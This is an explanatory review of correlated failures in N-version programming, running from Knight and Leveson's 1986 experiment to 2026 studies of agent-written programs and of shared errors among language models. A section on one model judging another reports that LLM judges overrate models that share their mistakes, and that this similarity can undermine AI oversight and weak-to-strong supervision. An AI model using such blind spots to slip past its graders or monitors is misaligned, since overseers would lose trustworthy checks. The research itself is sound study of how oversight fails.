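The critics said the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method in the critics' own earlier papers, and that the critics had also used students. They defended the quality of their versions by citing failure rates of 0.07% of inputs for the average version and 0.004% for the average group of three taking a majority vote. In an earlier experiment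 by Kelly at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the rates were 27% and 20%, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

The critics' main counterexample was a later UCLA experiment, in which programmers wrote six versions of flight-control software in six languages. They found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected to counting identical faults, because an adjudicator compares outputs. A vote is therefore at risk whenever versions fail on the same input, even if their faults are different. The UCLA group had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence, so its fault counts could not contradict the 1986 result. A team that included Kelly later tested 20 programs from a NASA experiment for independence and also rejected it.

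Joseph also argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the versions make the same error, so failures with different outputs should not count against the system. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when one is needed has also failed. They recounted the votes separately for each of the 241 outputs, and the results did not change.

They also disagreed about what makes versions diverse. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and the one for the launch task only six, which the critics took as a sign that the launch task left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson thought their specification left more room. It was short because it left out algorithms, whereas the UCLA specification prescribed many of them and also fixed intermediate results for the versions to compare.

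The two sides of the dispute were partly arguing about different claims. Avizienis had conjectured that similar errors would have a "low probability", without giving a number, while Knight and Leveson tested strict independence. Their result rules out calculating a system's reliability by multiplying the failure rates of its versions, but it does not show that voting is useless. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used Knight and Leveson's data to calculate that a vote among three versions fails 19 times less often than a single version on average, which means it removes about 95% of failures. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have removed about 99.8%, so the actual failure rate of the vote is more than thirty times what independence would predict.

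The critics' conjecture about better development later received some support. Bishop reports that a flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell used an improved process and much more acceptance testing. Afterwards, no faults due to the specification remained, and 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. Extra versions are less necessary, however, when almost every version is correct.

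Testing may remove faults unique to one version more easily than faults that versions share. In the six-language experiment, 82 faults were found before acceptance, including one identical pair. Only 11 were found later, and these included another identical pair. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same cases as programmers do.

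### How different mistakes cause failures on the same input

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors could also cause correlated failures in the 27 programs. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* reports the same for the 20 NASA programs. Removing a shared misunderstanding would therefore not be enough to make failures independent.

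One mechanism is error masking, which Bishop discovered while investigating programs for a nuclear reactor. Many of the conditions in the launch task are true if at least one group of points meets a requirement. A program that misjudges one group therefore gives a wrong output only on inputs where no other group meets the requirement, and those inputs are the same for every program.

Suppose two programs have unrelated mistakes, each causing an internal error on 1% of inputs, and other groups of points hide such errors in both programs on the same 95% of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on 0.05% of inputs. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005%, which is twenty times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Bishop estimates that masking could raise coincident failures in the launch task by one or two orders of magnitude and suggests that the task may be close to a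 worst case. But little masking was possible in the NASA programs, and coincident failures still limited the gain from voting there.

The reactor programs also included pairs of faults that never made both programs fail on the same input. One program erred only by outputting 1 when the correct output was 0, and the other erred only by outputting 0 when the correct output was 1.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

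In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original launch specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools and correct their own work. The researchers used 23 pairings of agent software and model, each with Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 configurations that each wrote one program. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma.

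Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve were never delivered in usable form, five crashed at once and four gave a wrong output. The researchers ran the 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, a difference of 29 standard deviations. The researchers also rejected independence within each language. In a separate analysis, Shape of Code got somewhat different counts for each language but reached the same conclusion.

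Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circumcircle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three. A program with this mistake would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

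Programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents made this mistake. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs written in different languages and 63% of pairs written in the same language. Using different agent software made a similarly small difference, with exact matches in 55% of pairs from different agents and 65% of pairs from the same agent.

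### What the vote of three removed

To find out whether redundancy still helped, Ron and colleagues tried every group of three among the 48 programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

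| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Mean failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Failures removed by the vote | 95% | 66% |

The average gain depends heavily on one program, whose 10,469 failures make up 56% of the total used to calculate the single-program mean. A program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, so a second round of acceptance testing would probably have excluded it.

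The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 21 programs that ever failed, including the worst one, all fail on the same 419 inputs. In this pattern, an average program fails 387 times, 157 of them on these shared inputs and 230 on others. The vote removes nearly all of the 230, because almost no two programs fail on the same ones. But 31% of the possible groups of three contain at least two of the 18 programs, and those groups fail on all 419 shared inputs, so the vote reduces the shared failures only from 157 to 131, about a sixth.

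Without the worst program, the same pattern gives a mean of about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a vote of three, so the vote removes 29% of failures instead of 66%. In the 1986 data, the vote still removes 91% of failures after the worst program is excluded, according to Littlewood and colleagues' figures. The agents wrote better programs than the students on average, but far more of them shared a mistake, so their votes failed more often. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different reference programs and test generators.

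Adding programs to the vote would reduce failures only slowly. On the shared inputs, the difficulty function is 18/48, or 0.375, so a vote of three would fail 31% of the time and a vote of five 27%. A vote of all 48 would always be right on these inputs, because 30 of the programs handle them correctly.

No vote can improve on the 27 programs that never failed. But a developer could not have identified them with 200 acceptance tests, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing them all. If the developer must choose blindly, voting protects well against a program with unusual faults but does little against the common fault.

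It is also unclear whether voting becomes more useful as programs improve. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that it does, which would make three ordinary versions a better investment than one excellent version. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst of the 1986 versions one at a time. The vote's advantage first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose to more than 40-fold for most of the smaller, better groups. They found the opposite trend in the NASA data, where the vote's advantage was smallest when single versions were most reliable. It ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on which sensors the experimenters had made fail.

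### Less than half of the possible gain

One task is not enough to tell how typical such an overlap is. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They asked each model for five programs in each of five languages with each of three prompts, for up to 900 programs per problem. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They had also excluded most of the original 1,651 problems, largely because they were too hard or too easy for the models, so the results apply to problems of intermediate difficulty.

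A group counted as reliable on a problem only if its majority passed every test. The average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. To judge these small gains, the researchers divided them by the gains that voting would have produced if the programs had kept their failure rates but failed independently.

| Members of the group | Share of the independent gain, three programs | Share of the independent gain, five programs |
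|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Groups from a single model gained the least from voting, but their absolute reliability was higher, at 0.92 for three programs and 0.94 for five, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for mixed groups. This is because strong models had more programs left after the initial filter, so they supplied most of the single-model groups. For example, if a strong model has 75 programs left on one problem and a weak one has 25, the strong model can form 67,525 different groups of three and the weak one only 2,300. The average for single-model groups is therefore mostly an average over strong models, and it does not show that using one model improves reliability.

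Programs written from the same prompt were barely more alike than programs from different prompts, even though one prompt simply asked for a solution, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for something unconventional. The choice of model made more difference, with C++ programs from the same model scoring 0.76 on a measure of similarity in code structure and programs from different models scoring 0.55. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs and found that particular models kept making the same mistakes, which may explain why changing the prompt had so little effect. On the problems where programs failed most alike, 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time came from four models.

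Different failures could also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same error. They used overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, to try to determine whether areas of the grid were connected, and ignored how the values were arranged. Voting can still help here, because the programs do not all fail on the same tests. But a few tests might make the programs look more diverse than they are.

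Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs, than on ordinary tests. Edge cases expose a limited number of weaknesses, including slow algorithms and running out of memory, and a program with a given weakness tends to fail all the tests that expose it. Nogueira and colleagues found that overlap averaged 2.0 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Part of this increase arises because each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases, and the score grows with the square root of the number of tests. After correcting for this, the correlation rises only from roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

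Some combinations did much better than average. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least overlap, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. The study did not include the largest models available at the time. The stronger models it tested had less overlap with other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

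### A more favourable result for pairs

A separate study from July 2026, which also has João Campos as a co-author, reached a more optimistic conclusion. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail. Such a pair succeeds more easily than a group that must win a vote, because one correct program is assumed to be enough. The study used 14 models and four languages to generate 24,800 programs for each of three contest problems. It compared them with programs that people had submitted to a contest website years earlier, before language models could have influenced them.

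The study's measure is the failure rate of an average program divided by that of an average pair. If single programs fail with probability p and failures are independent, this ratio is 1/p. The study compares programs of different quality by repeatedly discarding the least reliable ones until the average failure rate of the rest reaches a chosen level.

| Task and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
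|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence lengths (3n+1), 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Divisibility of factorials, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human program with an AI program gave the largest ratio in both rows. In some groups of programs for the sequence problem, such pairs did better than independence would predict, which Littlewood and Miller's model allows. On the third problem, finding the prime factors of a factorial, human pairs had a higher ratio than AI pairs (2,093 versus 1,206) at an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

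The largest ratios should be interpreted cautiously, because flawless programs can produce them without any diversity among the faulty ones. If one program in 1,000 is faulty and all the faulty ones fail on the same inputs, a random pair still fails 1,000 times less often than a single program. On the sequence problem, Almeida and colleagues report a ratio of 3,850 for AI programs in C++ at an average failure rate of 1 in 10 million. They had 3,848 flawless AI programs in C++, so adding a single faulty program would give almost the same ratio. The ratio for human-written programs, 1,427, is consistent with two faulty programs with identical failures and 2,853 flawless ones. The comparison at this failure rate therefore seems to depend on about three programs. The researchers also warn that a single remaining fault can dominate the results at such low failure rates.

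The two July studies disagree most about programming languages. Almeida and colleagues call the benefit of mixing languages an order-of-magnitude leap. On the sequence problem, a C++ program and a Java program, both written by AI, gave a ratio of 44,378, more than twice what independence would give at their average failure rate of 1 in 20,000. Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit, and the agents' launch programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages. Bishop also concluded from earlier experiments with people that the choice of language had little effect on shared faults. Almeida and colleagues' result comes from three problems and from groups with few faulty programs left, so the evidence from 224 problems is a better guide to what a developer can expect.

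Raising a model's temperature setting, which makes its output more random, had mixed effects. On the factorial divisibility problem, raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the number of usable programs from 3,723 to 1,964, while the ratio for AI pairs rose to 4.7, its highest value. On the prime-factor problem, the ratio stayed near 1.15. Temperature made no difference when the other program in the pair was written by a person.

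### Ambiguous specifications as a common cause

Faults caused by the specification can survive testing better than other faults. Bishop reports that in an early reactor-protection experiment called KFK, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but they made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In a later experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three versions of a similar program. Comparing the versions revealed seven faults, all due to the specification, but five of them affected only one version because the teams had interpreted the specification differently.

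Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused the shared faults, because it had been used and corrected in an earlier experiment and they saw no ambiguity behind the common mistakes. The agents' programs point to one possible exception. According to the specification, programmers can measure an angle in either direction and get the same result. This is true in exact arithmetic, but when numbers are compared to six significant digits, the two directions give different answers for some inputs. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on such inputs because they measured the angle differently from the reference program.

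Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle problem better than the circle problem, which caused far more failures. The specification requires checking whether a circle can contain three points, and this has only one reasonable meaning. The programmers got the geometry wrong, though a clearer text might have warned them about the difficulty.

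Almeida and colleagues' sequence problem may contain a similar trap. It asks for the longest sequence that starts from any number between i and j, and they tested every combination of i from 1 to 100 and j from 1 to 50. On 3,725 of these 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. That is exactly the number of combinations in which i is larger than j, and a program that counts upwards from i to j without first checking their order would fail on all of them. Smaller, openly available models also did badly on these tests, so here the quality of the model mattered more than whether the programmer was a person or an AI.

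A good process can remove many such problems. Teams in the NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions each about the specification, compared with 11 in the later experiment by Iowa and Rockwell. The organisers of the later experiment sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. In some earlier experiments, teams also worked from different specifications of the same task, but Bishop considers the benefit uncertain because the specifications might not mean the same thing.

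Shared training data is another possible source of the AI programs' common mistakes. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) examined models trained on the buggy version of a piece of code, the corrected version, or both. The models reproduced bugs more often than fixes in every case, especially when they had been trained on only the buggy version. None of the experiments with AI-written programs separates the effect of training data from that of task difficulty.

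The programs in these experiments are also small. Those by Knight and Leveson's students had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and the two July 2026 studies used contest problems. Nogueira and colleagues argue that such problems are a best case for independence, since they have precise specifications and none of the complicated dependencies of larger systems. But larger systems leave more room for different designs, and the experiments do not show which effect is stronger. Knight and Leveson noted that many faults in large systems occur in the connections between components, and that their experiment could not include these connections.

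All these tests also treat the reference program or its expected outputs as correct. If the specification is wrong, every version that follows it will pass the tests, and a vote among them will give the wrong answer. Bishop therefore suggests that functional diversity may be more useful, since it gives some protection against mistakes in the requirements.

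## Surveys of existing language models: shared mistakes, voting and judging

Experiments with independently written programs need new programs for every task. Existing language models are easier to compare, because hundreds of them have already answered the same test questions. Public leaderboards, which rank models by test score, often include each model's answer to each question. Researchers can use these records to look for shared mistakes without running any models.

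### Measuring shared mistakes

The simplest measure of how similar two models are is how often they give the same answer, but this mostly reflects their accuracy. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and fail independently, both are right on 81%, so they agree at least that often. Two independent models that are each right on half of the questions may agree on little more than 25%. Accurate models would therefore look similar by this measure even if their mistakes were unrelated.

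Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid this by measuring error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions that both get wrong. Two models that choose at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten.

Error agreement covers only the questions that both models get wrong, and how often that happens matters just as much. If two models each fail on 20% of questions, fail together on 10% and have an error agreement of 0.6, they give the same wrong answer on 6% of questions. A system that stops whenever they disagree would let those wrong answers through and stop on another 24% of questions. If the models failed together on only 4% of questions, as they would if their failures were independent, the system would let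 through wrong answers on 2.4% of questions at the same error agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers right and wrong answers together:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement on a question is the probability that the two models pick the same option when each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the models' accuracies, measured as the average probability each gives the right option, and k is the number of options per question. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and the maximum is 1.

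With ten options, two models that are 90% accurate and agree on 87% of questions have a similarity of 0.31, the same as two models that are 50% accurate and agree on 50% of questions. The measure also rises when the same questions are hard for both models, even if they choose different wrong answers, because the formula for chance agreement treats all questions as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this kind of overlap for any versions that share a difficulty function.

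### Accurate models share more of their mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They analysed 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the random level.

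On Hugging Face, error agreement was 0.066 higher for two models from the same company and 0.076 higher for two models with the same base architecture, with other characteristics held equal. It was about 0.05 higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Accuracy had a stronger effect on HELM, where the same difference in accuracy added about 0.135 and coming from the same company added only 0.022.

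Goel and colleagues found the same tendency with their own measure of similarity. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, but it was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. A designer who wants to combine the most accurate models may therefore find that they are also the most similar.

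Buying models from different suppliers also doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost none on these questions.

### Attractive wrong answers and faulty answer keys

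Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models can often make the same mistake without sharing any training data. If 80% of wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and 10% to each of the others, two independent models that are both wrong match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. That is higher than the average on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The chance level that Goel and colleagues use also does this.

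People also choose some of the same wrong options. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compares people and language models on 502 reading questions. The wrong option that models chose most often was also people's most common wrong choice on 53.9% of questions, compared with 34.9% expected by chance. Models therefore seem to choose these options partly because of the questions themselves, or because of habits of thought picked up from human text.

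*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for tempting wrong answers. To judge whether two of its 38 models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance, the paper uses the wrong answers of the other 36 as a baseline. If most of those models chose the same wrong answer, a match on it counts as ordinary. A match on a falsehood that all 38 models learned from the same source would also count as ordinary, so the correction can identify pairs that are more alike than most but cannot measure a common cause that affects every model.

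Tests without answer options avoid the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the errors of two models on the same questions still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

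Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, gave five models 500 everyday calculations, also without answer options. The correlation between two models' correctness on the same tasks ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. Most of the researchers work for the company whose online calculators supplied the correct answers. The scoring was so strict that a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9 counted as a failure. Rounding caused 35% of all errors, so some of the correlation may come from a shared habit of rounding.

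A mistake in the answer key, by contrast, makes two models that both give the true answer appear to have made the same mistake. This matters most for accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and the models' real mistakes are independent and random. Two models that are truly right on 60% of questions would have an error agreement of 0.36, close to the random level. Two that are truly right on 95% would have an error agreement of 0.89, because most of their apparent joint failures would be mistakes in the key. Goel and colleagues' similarity would be 0.02 for the first pair and 0.35 for the second.

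A faulty answer key alone could therefore make more accurate models seem to share more mistakes. Kim and colleagues scored models against the benchmarks' own keys, as did Goel and colleagues. But the effect is small at moderate accuracy, and Llama-3.1-70B, one of the stronger models Goel and colleagues tested, answered only 51% of their questions correctly. Faulty keys are therefore unlikely to explain most of their trend, but they would distort the same comparison among models that answer nearly everything correctly.

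Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing these changed the average error that models shared on a question by only 5.3%, so a faulty key was not the main cause of the shared errors. Tieman and Markou's correction also removes part of the effect of a wrong key, because the other 36 models will tend to agree on the true answer. Kohli scored nine models against the majority view of 100 people on each item, which protects against a single careless labeller. But people disagreed most on a third of those items, so a model that failed may only have taken the minority view.

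Statistics alone cannot always separate these causes. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026), which is about tests for students, warns that wrong answers can concentrate on one option because of an incorrect answer key, a second correct option or a real misconception. It recommends inspecting the question before drawing a conclusion.

The way models choose between options can also create patterns in their errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the answers. It depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

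The two objections matter little for estimating how often a vote will fail on similar multiple-choice questions, because a vote fails if most models choose the same wrong option, whatever the reason. They matter more when someone uses error agreement to infer that models share a defect, or to predict how models will do on tasks without answer options.

### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to grade the answers of others, since human grading is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated more accurate models.

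This happens because the judge marks a model's answer as correct when both make the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong when the judge itself got the question wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, including 9% on which they give the same wrong answer, which the judge accepts. The judge also rejects the weaker model's right answers on the 5% of questions that only the judge gets wrong, so it scores the weaker model at 64% instead of 60%. If the two models failed independently and chose wrong options at random, the score would be about 51%. A judge can therefore overrate a weaker model only if the two share enough mistakes.

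Goel and colleagues studied judges that mark written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct solution. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

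Across all judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Much of this arises because accurate models are also more similar to capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and remained statistically significant for each. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not remove the bias, because that company's model can still make similar mistakes.

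Differences between models can also help when one trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns a task and then labels examples, which are used to train a larger model. Researchers hope people could similarly supervise systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger models were right on 75.1% of questions before training and 82.5% afterwards, while their supervisors were right on 79.2%.

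The larger model gained more on tasks where the two models had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the models. To see what ideal supervision could achieve, they also trained the larger models on correct labels. The larger models trained on the small supervisors' labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisors got right and the models trained on correct labels got wrong. Some of the gain therefore came from knowledge that only the supervisor had.

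### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests that have no single correct answer, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A similarity score near 1 means that two texts are very similar. The average score between two different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82.

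Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble may offer little real diversity if its members share training data and methods, but they do not determine what caused the similarities.

The scores look high partly because people compare them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are typically between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the original data for a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median score of 0.70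 to 0.72, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

However, between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured. The 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is better evidence that one model repeats itself than that different models give similar answers.

Counting ideas shows how similar the answers are more clearly than embeddings do. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 answers that 43 of the original models gave when asked for a metaphor involving time, and 90.2% compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit, but neither team measured how often people would choose it today.

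Rewording the request helped only partly. Telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés made their texts more varied, and the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't increase significantly. Changing the prompt also had little effect on the mistakes in AI-written programs.

Models can give similar answers to open-ended questions without coincident failure, since an unoriginal metaphor is not an error. When several models list the ways a plan could go wrong, the important failure is for all of them to leave out the same danger, and neither study measured this.

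### Votes compared with the best single model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions written and checked for the study. The models' average accuracy was 74.6%. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, but four models beat it, the best being Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%. If the models had kept their individual accuracies but failed independently, the vote would have been right on about 98% of questions, so the weak models alone do not explain why it did worse than the best ones.

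At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7%. The figure is therefore little evidence that the group as a whole "knows" the answer, as Manrique and colleagues conclude, though they add that no simple vote can recover it. An adjudicator could use these answers only if it could tell which model was right.

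When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers examined the ten hardest questions and found that some failures came from flaws in the test. Two questions referred to a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". On other questions, the correct answer was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a more specific option.

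The researchers also found that models clustered by ability rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, they measured closeness by plain agreement, which is higher for any two accurate models, so the clusters are weak evidence about which models share mistakes.

Kohli, whose nine judges were worth about two independent votes, compared the panel with its best member on three sets of 1,000 items. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations.

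| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| MNLI, nine models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI, nine models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI, nine models | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison somewhat favors the best single model, because researchers identified it after scoring all the models on the same questions. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A designer without scored examples might have chosen a worse model, and a vote gives some protection against that. With scored examples, however, the designer could often match or beat the vote with a single model.

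Kohli also tried giving more accurate judges more weight and using another established method that estimates each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Unanimous answers were also sometimes wrong. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges of that accuracy would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong label. A system that accepted only unanimous answers would have accepted 29 wrong ones and stopped on more than two-thirds of the items.

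A vote can do better than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checks automatically generated product labels in online shops. Its 21 judges, made by combining models with different prompts, are worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

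### Mixing models or asking one model repeatedly

Asking one model the same question many times is the easiest way to build an ensemble. Its answers vary because language models choose words partly at random. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested how much this helps with numerical estimates. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged the estimates on the same scale. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%, and by no more than 5.4% for any model.

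To explain this, the researchers split each error into the model's average error on that question and a random remainder. Averaging repeated answers removes only the remainder. About 91% of the variance in errors came from the average errors, so averaging could help only a little. If each model's errors had been equally likely to fall above or below the true value on every question, averaging 30 answers would have reduced the typical error by 74% to 79%.

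Mixing five models of similar accuracy produced 6.6% less error than the average team made up of copies of one of those models. Some of the models' average errors cancelled out, but most were in the same direction. None of the 4,928 mixtures examined was significantly better than the best team made up of copies of a single model.

Letting the models discuss their answers did not help much either. The models first answered alone, then saw each other's estimates and could revise their own in two further rounds. By the end, the spread of estimates within a team had fallen by 93%, but the average error on each question had barely changed. An adjudicator should therefore not treat agreement after a discussion as independent confirmation.

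Eleven of the 15 models were small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the experiment does not show how much mixing would help larger models. But the results are consistent with those for AI-written programs, where voting also helped more when the programs came from different models.

### Choosing an ensemble by how its text compresses

If mixing models at random brings only a small benefit, a designer may want to choose models that are less likely to share mistakes. The most direct way to find them is to test models on the intended task, but this requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou instead look for differences in ordinary text, using 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues.

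Their measure starts with file compression, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts have similar patterns, compressing them together takes much less space than compressing them separately. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed sizes of two texts and C(xy) the size when they are joined. The distance between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

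If the texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If the second text repeats more of the first, they might compress to 550 bytes together, which gives a distance of 0.3.

Length and the choice of characters also affect compression, so the researchers shuffle the bytes of each text and measure the distance again. Shuffling preserves length and character frequencies but destroys words and sentences. They then subtract the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance predicts. A high score means two models arrange their text more differently than length and character frequencies would predict.

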